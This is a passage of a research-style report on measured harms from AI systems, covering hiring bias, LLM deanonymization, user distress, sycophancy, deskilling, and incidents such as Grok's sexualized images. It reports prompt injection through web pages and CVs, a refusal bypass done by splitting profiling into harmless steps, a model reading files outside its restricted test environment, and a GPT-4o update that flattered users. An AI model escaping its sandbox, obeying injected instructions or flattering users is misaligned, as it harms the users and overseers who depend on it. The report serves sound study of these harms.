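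The experiment probably overstates how far an experienced recruiter would defer to the AI. Participants had little time and four equally good candidates, so they had nothing to lose by following it, whereas a recruiter might resist a recommendation to pass over someone clearly better. But close decisions are common in hiring. When participants took a test of unconscious associations beforehand, they selected candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job about 13% more often, but no individual comparison was statistically significant.

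Using several models is not a dependable safeguard either, because their errors overlap, and shared errors can lead to the same person being rejected everywhere. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured this overlap on multiple-choice tests. In a set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater for models from the same company and for more accurate models, even when those came from different companies.

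The researchers then simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of the agreement between models is legitimate, because a weak applicant should do badly with any competent recruiter. A comparison with 20 human recruiters would show how much of the exclusion comes from using AI.

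### What developers test and what employers use

Developers run bias tests but keep these separate from their frontier safety policies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report released with the model in September, puts the Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations in one chapter and bias in another, under "Safeguards and harmlessness". OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 likewise has a chapter on bias just before the one on its Preparedness Framework.

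The tests also differ from a hiring audit. Anthropic uses the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about people in short scenes. OpenAI's "first-person fairness" test checks whether a chatbot treats its users differently depending on who they seem to be. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 performed much like earlier models on bias and integrity. Such a comparison may reveal a decline from one model to the next, but it does not show how the model would rank applicants for a particular company.

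Anthropic's September card applies a threshold to harmful manipulation, although the Responsible Scaling Policy sets none for it. A version of the model without safeguards scored in the "Tier 2" range on a test of running influence campaigns. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the test had become so easy that it no longer distinguished between models.

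Outside researchers face a different obstacle because they rarely know what employers use. Karvonen and Marks's results suggest that if two companies gave the same model different instructions, one could have a large gap and the other almost none. Roy and colleagues therefore treat readiness for use as a property of the whole system, including its prompts, screening rules and user permissions. Vendors' assurances are a weak substitute for knowing how a system is set up. According to *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), a 2020 study found that vendors' claims about reducing bias often did not match any technically sound definition of fairness.

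Audits with invented candidates can also show only that a model would treat two people differently, not which real applicants lost an interview. A rejected applicant seldom knows what software the employer used or how other applicants fared. Courts may be able to find out more. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software many large employers use, must face class-action claims of discrimination by race, sex and age. It is similarly hard for outsiders to study how government agencies use models. The trials in Hofmann and colleagues' study, for example, were hypothetical.

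### Four routes to a loss of privacy

An AI system can expose personal information in four ways, and each needs its own test:

- memorization: the model repeats personal details from its training data;
- inference: it works out facts about a person from text that does not mention them;
- linking: it connects an anonymous account to a real name, or to another account;
- leaks by agents: a system with access to someone's files or messages passes on their contents.

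To test for memorization, researchers can give a model the start of a document from its training data and see whether it produces the rest word for word. The result is hard to interpret. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) cites a 2025 study of how models may complete text word for word without having explicitly trained on it, and research warning that blocking exact copies gives a false sense of privacy. Developers also try to address the problem before training. OpenAI, for instance, filters its training data to reduce the amount of personal information.

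Filtering training data does little to stop models from inferring personal information, because they infer it from text they are given after training. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), the first comprehensive study of this ability, found that models could infer personal attributes from ordinary text on a previously impossible scale. Neither anonymizing the text nor training the models to behave well was an effective defense at the time. The paper also described a chatbot that draws out personal information through apparently harmless questions, so that users supply the evidence without realizing it.

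Inference can also contribute to bias. The models that inferred an applicant's unstated race from an alumni group then treated the applicant differently because of it.

### Linking anonymous accounts to people

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether AI agents could identify people from what they had written online. The relevant measures are precision, the share of the agent's identifications that are correct, and recall, the share of all the people in the test whom it correctly identifies. An agent that seldom guesses can have high precision and low recall.

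The researchers needed people whose identities they could check, so they chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their profiles to LinkedIn. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of what remained to an agent with web search. The agent identified 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, a precision of 90% and a recall of 67%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so a correct identification cost roughly $1.50 to $6. A human investigator might have needed hours for each person.

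Anthropic published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, with some details removed to protect privacy. Lermen and colleagues also tried the agent on 33 of these interviews and believe that it correctly identified nine people and wrongly identified two. Nobody could fully verify these matches, because the scientists' identities were not public.

In a larger experiment, a system that used language models to match Hacker News accounts with LinkedIn profiles achieved 45.1% recall at 99% precision, compared with 0.1% for an older method without language models. Most of the gain came from having a model reason about the most promising candidates. Without that step, recall was 4.4%. Matching the same person's accounts across different film communities on Reddit was much harder, with 2.8% recall at the same precision.

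These figures are probably too high for people who try to stay anonymous. The Hacker News users had linked to their real names, so they may have been careless about what else they revealed. In the matching experiments, accounts usually had a true match among the candidates, which would not be the case in practice. Precision falls when fewer accounts have a match. Suppose a system correctly identifies 45% of the accounts that have a match and wrongly names someone for 1% of those that don't. If 1,000 of 10,000 accounts have a match, it gets 450 right and 90 wrong, for a precision of 83%. If only 100 do, it gets 45 right and 99 wrong, so most of the people it names are not the account holders.

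For ethical reasons, Lermen and colleagues did not attack any truly anonymous Hacker News or Reddit accounts. They expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over to real accounts better than the recall. Their experiments show that the attack is cheap, but not how often anyone uses it. A victim of stalking or harassment would rarely know whether the attacker had used a language model.

### Leaks by agents with access to personal files

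In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document, hoping that an AI agent with access to a user's email and the web will obey them, for example by sending private files elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to attacks through third-party content rose from 96.23% to 99.79% in the company's automated tests, so the share of attacks that succeeded fell from about one in 27 to one in 476. Not every successful attack would leak personal data, and the rate in real use depends on how many attacks agents encounter and how skilled the attackers are.

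How a company sets up its system also matters. Roy and colleagues put instructions to AI screeners inside CVs, as some real applicants have done. Without controls, the instructions succeeded in as many as 96% of cases. Clearly marking the CV as evidence and specifying who had authority to change the rules cut this to below 6%.

An agent may also exceed its permissions without an attacker. During outside testing, one of Anthropic's partners saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its restricted test environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. In a hospital or law firm, the same behavior could expose confidential records.

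### Whether ability predicts these harms

Bias does not rise or fall reliably with capability. Larger models showed more dialect prejudice, but the racial gap in hiring changed direction between model generations, and the small Llama model had a larger gap than its bigger successor. A limit on the gap itself would work better for bias than a capability threshold, provided developers measured the gap with the prompts employers actually write.

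Leaks by agents don't fit a capability threshold well either, because the danger depends on the agent's access as well as its resistance to attack. OpenAI's newest model was more capable and harder to hijack, but people may trust a more capable agent with more of their files.

Inference and linking are different because the danger comes from the ability itself. In the matching experiment, better reasoning raised recall tenfold. A developer could set a threshold for this ability, such as correctly identifying a quarter of a fixed set of anonymous people at 99% precision for less than $10 each. The result would depend largely on which people were chosen. The matching system would easily exceed 25% recall on the Hacker News accounts but fall far short on the Reddit ones. A sensible test would include people who had tried to hide their identities and had agreed to take part.

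The safeguards would be harder to design than the test. Summarizing someone's posts, searching the web and comparing two profiles are ordinary tasks, and an earlier researcher got around a model's refusals by asking for such steps separately. A developer could watch for accounts that profile many strangers but could not monitor a model that people run on their own computers. Lermen and colleagues conclude that online platforms and their users will have to rethink what they expect from a pseudonym. Withholding the data was the only defense that generally worked for structured data such as film ratings, but an online forum cannot withhold its members' posts.

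## Usage records and studies over time

Most of the audits and persuasion experiments measured a model's answers or effects in a single sitting, under conditions researchers chose. Emotional dependence and loss of skill may take weeks or months of voluntary use to develop. Developers have looked for such harms in their records of real conversations, and researchers have followed the same people or institutions over time. The records show many users in distress, and the longer studies show people growing attached to chatbots, but the measured effects on well-being are mostly small or absent.

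### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. At the company's stated count of about 800 million weekly users, the rates imply these numbers of people:

- possible signs of psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania (abnormally high energy and mood): 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people;
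- explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent: 0.15%, or about 1.2 million;
- signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT: 0.15%, or about 1.2 million.

Some users appear in more than one group, so the totals cannot be added together. Shares of messages are lower than shares of users. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages, which Gizmodo converted to 1.8 million messages a week. By September 2026 ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). At the same rates, that would mean at least 700,000 people in the first group and 1.5 million in each of the others, but the rates may have changed along with the model and its users.

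To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of such conversations, asked outside clinicians to review them, and searched real traffic for matches. The company acknowledges that finding most real cases of something so rare means accepting some false alarms. To illustrate with invented error rates, suppose that only 0.02% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and that the search found all of them but wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else. The reported rate would be 0.07%, and about five of every seven people flagged would have shown no such signs. If the search instead missed many real cases, the true rate would be higher than the published one.

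Even accurate rates would not show that ChatGPT caused the distress. Among 800 million people, many would have psychotic episodes or suicidal thoughts in any given week even without chatbots. Someone already in crisis at night may write to ChatGPT because nobody else is awake. The count also includes conversations that helped, for example by directing the user to a crisis line. To isolate the chatbot's effect, researchers would need to know how the same people would have fared without it, and they cannot learn that from usage records.

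Attachment to ChatGPT raises the same question of cause. The rates also don't measure how many people died or were gravely injured because of a chatbot, which OpenAI's definition of severe harm would require.

### The October 2025 update and baseline testing

OpenAI published these estimates to explain an update to ChatGPT's default model, which it had released on 3 October after working with more than 170 clinicians. It tested the new version and the previous one, from August, on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area, and used another model to grade the replies. Clinicians also compared the new version with the older GPT-4o.

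| Area | Acceptable replies, August version | Acceptable replies, October version | Undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% | 92% | 39% fewer |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% fewer |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% fewer |

In real traffic, OpenAI estimated that unsatisfactory replies fell by 65% in the first two areas and by about 80% in the third.

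The automated scores probably overstate the improvement. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Almost any different model would score better on such cases. OpenAI also used the same descriptions of good and bad replies to train the new version and to grade it. The clinicians' judgments are a more independent check, although the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. None of these results shows whether users fared better afterwards.

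OpenAI had no tests for emotional reliance or psychosis when it released the August version, and learned how badly the model did only when it ran new tests later. A capability evaluation would not have helped. Between August and October, the model got much better at handling psychosis and mania without becoming more capable in any obvious way. Its share of correct answers on a standard test of factual questions slipped from 46% to 44%.

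OpenAI then added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its baseline safety testing for future models. This makes emotional reliance part of routine pre-release testing, even though it is on neither list in the Preparedness Framework. However, the announcement does not specify a score that would stop a release, and a pre-release test still cannot follow a user over several months.

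In 2026 OpenAI published MentalHealthBench, an open set of tests developed with more than 80 mental health experts, because most earlier evaluations had focused on emergencies and neglected everyday conversations. The company has also changed the product around the model, introducing parental controls in September 2025 and announcing, in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact.

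### Disempowerment patterns in Claude conversations

Anthropic's records offer a closer look at what goes wrong in such conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk that the conversation would leave users with false beliefs or lead them to judge or act against their own values. It takes three forms:

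- reality distortion: the model might confirm a user's belief that the government is following them;
- value judgment distortion: a user might let the model decide whether their partner is a bad person;
- action distortion: a user might let the model write a breakup message and send it word for word.

One model screened out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential of each kind. The researchers then used a privacy-preserving tool to group similar conversations and summarize them.

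Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two forms were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance because of an acute crisis. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three forms. The rate was less than 1% for conversations about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

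Something can have the potential to disempower people without harming them. Sharma and colleagues note that doctors have this potential, because patients rely on them for treatment and information. Signs of harm were less common. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, and many regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted. The researchers consider these figures a lower bound, since people who regret something may never return to tell the chatbot.

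The model's ratings are approximate, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise. When checked against human judgments, more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of the human one. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a rater that always answered "mild" would meet it for every conversation except the severe ones.

They also looked for a trend. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so they used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have contributed, but there are other explanations:

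- users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude;
- more vulnerable people may have started using it or rating it;
- better models may have drawn fewer complaints about simple mistakes, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of those rated.

The rates also rose within the riskier topics, so a shift toward those topics cannot fully explain the increase. The kind of monitoring trigger that could supplement capability thresholds would have detected this rise, but the developer would still have had to find out what to fix.

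Users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more favorably than average. Ratings were also above average when users had adopted distorted beliefs, and fell below average mainly when users expressed regret. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that people prefer flattering replies, and it adds to the concern about training models on user ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested a scoring model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. Selecting the replies it scored highest did not substantially change the rate of disempowering ones.

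### Trials lasting several weeks

A randomized trial can separate a chatbot's effect from the circumstances that lead people to use it, because it assigns people to different versions at random. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the researchers registered their main questions in advance and paid each participant $100.

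On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month but spent slightly less time socializing. Every group used a chatbot, so holidays or the change of season might explain both results. Participants assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

Those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, and socialized less, even after the researchers adjusted for differences at the start. But participants chose how long to use it, and someone who grew lonelier during the month may have used it more as a result. Among people with equal usage, those who used voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who used text. But the more expressive voice also led people to use it for longer, 6.16 minutes a day compared with 4.35 for text, and a comparison at equal usage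 leaves out any harm from the extra time.

A later analysis of the same trial, *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), found a clearer shift. Among participants assigned to personal topics, the preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3% and the preference for an AI rose by 11.6%. Preferences hardly changed among those assigned to impersonal topics. Because topics were assigned at random, the difference is good evidence that the personal conversations changed people's preferences, but it doesn't show that participants confided in their friends any less.

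The UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford studied the chatbot's manner. Whereas Karvonen and Marks edited a model's activations to remove bias, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, edited them to make a model more or less eager for a relationship:

v′ = v + λs

Here v is the model's original activation, s is a direction associated with friendliness, and λ sets the dose. At λ = 1 the model was very warm and claimed to have feelings, and at λ = −1 it was cold and formal. The researchers assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one of five doses and had them talk to the model every weekday for four weeks.

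The warmer versions were initially 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. Attachment, however, grew over the month. People felt sadder when a conversation ended, and this sadness was 6 points higher on average with the warmer versions. People who had used those versions were also more interested in having an AI companion in future. None of this measurably helped or harmed their emotional or social health.

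Attachment peaked at a moderate dose of warmth, about 0.5. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was equivalent to a dose of 0.28. Changing the model's manner had little effect on the coherence of its writing, so a developer could increase this harm too without making the model more capable.

Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants showed signs of dependency, meaning that they liked the AI less over time but were sadder to leave it. If both trends were random, about a quarter of people would show this pattern by chance, so the difference between versions is more informative than the overall share. For every 23 people who used a warm model instead of a cold one, one more showed the pattern.

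*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans that tested whether flattery from AI affects people's other relationships. Participants had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with either a sycophantic or a neutral model. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The sycophantic group did not spend less time with other people, but by the end they were nearly as inclined to ask the AI for advice as to ask close friends and family.

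The effect is small, and it may be larger than in ordinary use because the researchers chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise. The study compared two chatbots, so it does not show that flattered users were less satisfied than people who used no chatbot. In a separate experiment, 54.6% of 500 participants chose the sycophantic model over neutral and challenging ones, which suggests that offering people a choice would not solve the problem.

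People also act on what chatbots tell them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships reported following its advice, but they were no better off than people who had chatted about hobbies. The researchers blocked harmful advice during the trial, and without that filter 22 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful reply. At that rate, a million such conversations would expose about 9,600 people to one.

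In a five-day trial with 992 participants, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, found that how close people felt to a chatbot depended more on repeated conversations than on whether the chatbot knew anything about them.

Studies of companion chatbots have found different effects over different periods. In the one-week study *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants felt less lonely after each daily session, and on four of the seven days they were significantly less lonely than a control group. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion app Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. Both could be right, since a conversation may relieve loneliness for an evening without improving well-being over the following year. But the Character.AI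 users chose how they used the app, and people whose friendships were already fading may have turned to it. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants completed the second survey, and the researchers used a statistical correction for the dropouts but could not observe how they had fared.

The randomized trials are reassuring about the average user over a few weeks, but they reveal little about rare, grave harms. If one user in 100,000 were gravely harmed, a trial with 2,000 participants would have only about a 2% chance of including such a person. Researchers also monitor participants and filter dangerous replies, which makes serious harm less likely than in ordinary use.

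### Lost skill and growing sameness

People who rely on AI may get worse at doing the same work without it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study that measured this directly in doctors. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues examined records from four Polish centers that perform colonoscopies, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. The centers had introduced an AI tool that points out possible adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

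The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unassisted procedures before the tool arrived and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. If the rate had stayed the same, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients instead of 145. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the drop could be minor or very serious.

The doctors may have grown used to the tool and become less attentive without it. But the later patients may also have been healthier, particularly if doctors reserved the tool for those they considered most at risk, and the time of year or other changes at the centers may have contributed. In a prospective trial, researchers can plan the comparison before the tool arrives. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) used this design to study doctors with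 different levels of experience. The Polish tool was a specialized image detector, so the Polish study doesn't show whether chatbots have a similar effect on lawyers, programmers or students.

Using AI assistants can also make writing and ideas more alike, according to two 2024 studies cited by Sharma and colleagues, one by Anderson and colleagues and the other by Padmakumar and He. If 30 students each independently choose one of 20 equally appealing arguments for an essay, the class will cover about 16 of the arguments on average. If 24 of them instead take one of three arguments that a chatbot suggests, the class will cover only seven or eight.

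An experiment can show that an assistant narrows the range of ideas in one task, but showing that a whole culture is becoming less varied is harder, because shared textbooks, search engines and exam requirements also push people toward the same ideas. Writers may borrow a chatbot's phrasing while keeping their own opinions, so researchers need to measure style and substance separately.

### What logs, trials and before-and-after studies can establish

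These methods have different strengths, and a claim about harm is most convincing when several of them agree.

| Evidence | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | Real behavior on a huge scale, including rare events | No comparison with people who did not use the chatbot |
| Randomized trials | Can show that a chatbot or its design caused a change | Usually last only weeks, with paid participants |
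| Before-and-after studies | Can show how the work of a real institution changed | Other changes may have happened at the same time |

Trials and usage logs both support the case against excessive flattery. Trials show that it can change how people see their relationships, and logs show that validating users' beliefs is the most common route to reality distortion in real conversations. The evidence on lost skill is weaker because it depends heavily on one before-and-after study.

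None of this research measures whether chatbots have changed a country's rates of suicide, psychosis or loneliness, whether entire professions are losing skills, or whether public debate has become narrower. It also doesn't test the theory that many small harms could leave a society too fragile to withstand a shock. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects on individuals could become important across hundreds of millions of users. That is plausible, but it depends on whether a loss of 0.19 points in social satisfaction lasts, fades or grows after three weeks.

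More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, so researchers will struggle to find a comparable population that does not use chatbots. They could instead compare schools or hospitals that adopt AI at different times, or ask users for permission to link their conversations to their health records. Linking the records would be more informative, but it would require very sensitive data and the developer's cooperation.

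Developers hold most of the logs and largely decide what outsiders learn from them. OpenAI publishes some aggregated data, including the figures on growth and types of use in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Other findings stay inside the company. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an employee gave the New York Times a document that classed about 15% of ChatGPT conversations as requests for life advice, nearly half of them about relationships and other interpersonal problems. OpenAI's own researchers had warned that the chatbot's relationship advice could inflame emotions.

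Sharma and colleagues published their definitions and prompts so that other companies could run the same analysis on their own conversations. Shi and colleagues propose that regulators require independent audits of whether heavy use of AI for emotional support is associated with loneliness and less human contact. Auditors would need to follow the same users for months, whereas OpenAI's published rates cover one week and Anthropic's study treated each conversation separately.

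## Incidents that no capability threshold would have caught

Companies, regulators and courts investigate incidents and publish some of their findings, which can explain why a particular product went wrong. Usage records cover millions of people but seldom explain this. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. The following winter, people used the chatbot Grok to make millions of sexualized images. Families have sued Character.AI and OpenAI over the deaths of teenagers. These harms arose mainly from how the products behaved, how the companies designed them and who could use them, and frontier safety policies have no thresholds for these factors.

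### OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using every week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that the model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI later wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

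Nine days before the rollout, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and assigned it partly to the Model Spec. None of the three areas the framework still tracked covered flattery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec has a section against sycophancy. But OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, so its process had no step for checking the update against that section.

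Keeping the persuasion category would probably have made no difference. A test of how well a model can change people's minds does not measure how readily it agrees with them. OpenAI also reserves its frontier tests for models that might be among the most capable, and this update was one of a series adjusting the personality and helpfulness of a model almost a year old.

The fault came from training. OpenAI has a model write replies, scores them with several "reward signals", and adjusts the model to produce more of what scores well. The signals reflect, among other things, whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable replies.

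Giving user ratings more weight can make a flattering reply outscore an honest one. Suppose the honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while the flattering one scores 6 and 9. The honest reply wins by 7.7 to 6.3 if user ratings make up 10% of the total, but the flattering reply wins by 7.5 to 6.5 if they make up half. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

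OpenAI's review before launch had several parts, and the results were mostly good:

- automated tests of skills such as math and coding, and of personality, generally looked fine;
- in an A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one on a small number of users, people seemed to like the update;
- safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly looked for direct harm by a malicious user;
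- some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was "slightly off", although nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy.

OpenAI gave more weight to users' approval than to testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because, like the new reward signal, it relied heavily on whether users liked the replies. A model that had learned to please people would do well on both.

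Users reported the problem, and OpenAI acted without the involvement of a regulator or court. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, such as its deception, reliability or personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when they are hard to measure and the A/B results look good. This promise has the if-then form of a frontier safety policy, but it applies to how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do, and it leaves the cut-off to judgment. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its review and announce even subtle updates.

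Such a rule works only for behavior that someone examines. In the same account, OpenAI said its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release process. The company still had no release test for emotional reliance when it released the August version of ChatGPT's default model.

### Sexualized images made with Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns X. In late 2025, anyone on X could ask Grok's public account to alter a photo of a real person, and Grok would post the result publicly. Users asked it to undress women and children or put them in sexual positions. The requests surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Over the next nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions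 of Sexualized Images*, New York Times, 2026).

The Times estimated that at least 41% of these, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. It ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research and campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images and classed 12,995 of them as sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. From this, the group estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million images it believed Grok had made over a slightly longer period were sexualized.

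The center's figure is higher partly because it includes men and children. Its definition is also broad, covering anyone in underwear or swimwear, so it would count Musk's own picture of himself in a bikini. Other samples give a similar impression. *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud's report for the research group AI Forensics, found that 53% of 20,000 images from the last week of December and New Year's Day showed people in minimal clothing. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That is about 160,000 a day, while the Times's estimate implies an average of 200,000.

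The number of images of children is less certain. The center found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and extrapolated to a total of more than 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for mistakes in judging age. Some of these images may also fall outside the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. None of the estimates measures how many different people the images depicted or how many had consented.

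xAI had a frontier safety policy, its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. It concentrated on malicious use that could cause mass casualties, such as biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure, and on loss of control over AI systems. An altered photo of one woman falls under neither heading, and three million such photos do not either.

The EU's Digital Services Act should have caught the problem, because it requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. X had produced three annual risk reports, but none assessed Grok, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that Grok was either part of X or a related system, so X had no good reason to leave it out. The essay also cites a Washington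 Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Plaintiffs suing xAI allege that it failed to install industry-standard guardrails.

On 8 January, X let only paying users generate images through the Grok account, which greatly reduced the number of images. About a week later, it barred users from asking that account for images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

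By then regulators had begun to act:

- Britain: Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened a case against X on 12 January. According to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*, the data protection regulator opened another. By 14 October Ofcom had narrowed its case to illegal content and complaints, and had made no finding that X broke the law.
- California: the attorney general opened an investigation and, on 16 January, demanded that xAI halt the creation and distribution of the images, as the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) records.
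- European Union: on 26 January the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed Grok's risks before adding it to the platform. Vergnolle described the outcome as still open on 3 December.

Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to block a site, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). But the regulator decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, as Digital Policy Alert notes. The British investigation therefore concerns the platform that spread the images, not the developer that built the model and wrote the frontier policy.

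Reuters found that, despite the restrictions, Grok still produced sexualized images of people when users said outright that the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

The most lasting change so far is an EU ban, added to the AI Act, on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. It has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that it covers images of intimate body parts and sexually explicit acts, as well as child sexual abuse material. Many of the Grok images showed adults in swimwear or underwear, so some of them might still be lawful. A week before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament warned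 that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper way to enforce it. Vergnolle doubts that the EU needed a new prohibition and would prefer that it vigorously use the rules it already had.

### Lawsuits over the deaths of young users

Character.AI is an app on which people talk to chatbots that play characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February at age 14. The complaint alleged that the app drew him into a dependent and sexualized relationship with a chatbot and did not respond adequately when he mentioned suicide. Families in other states later filed similar suits.

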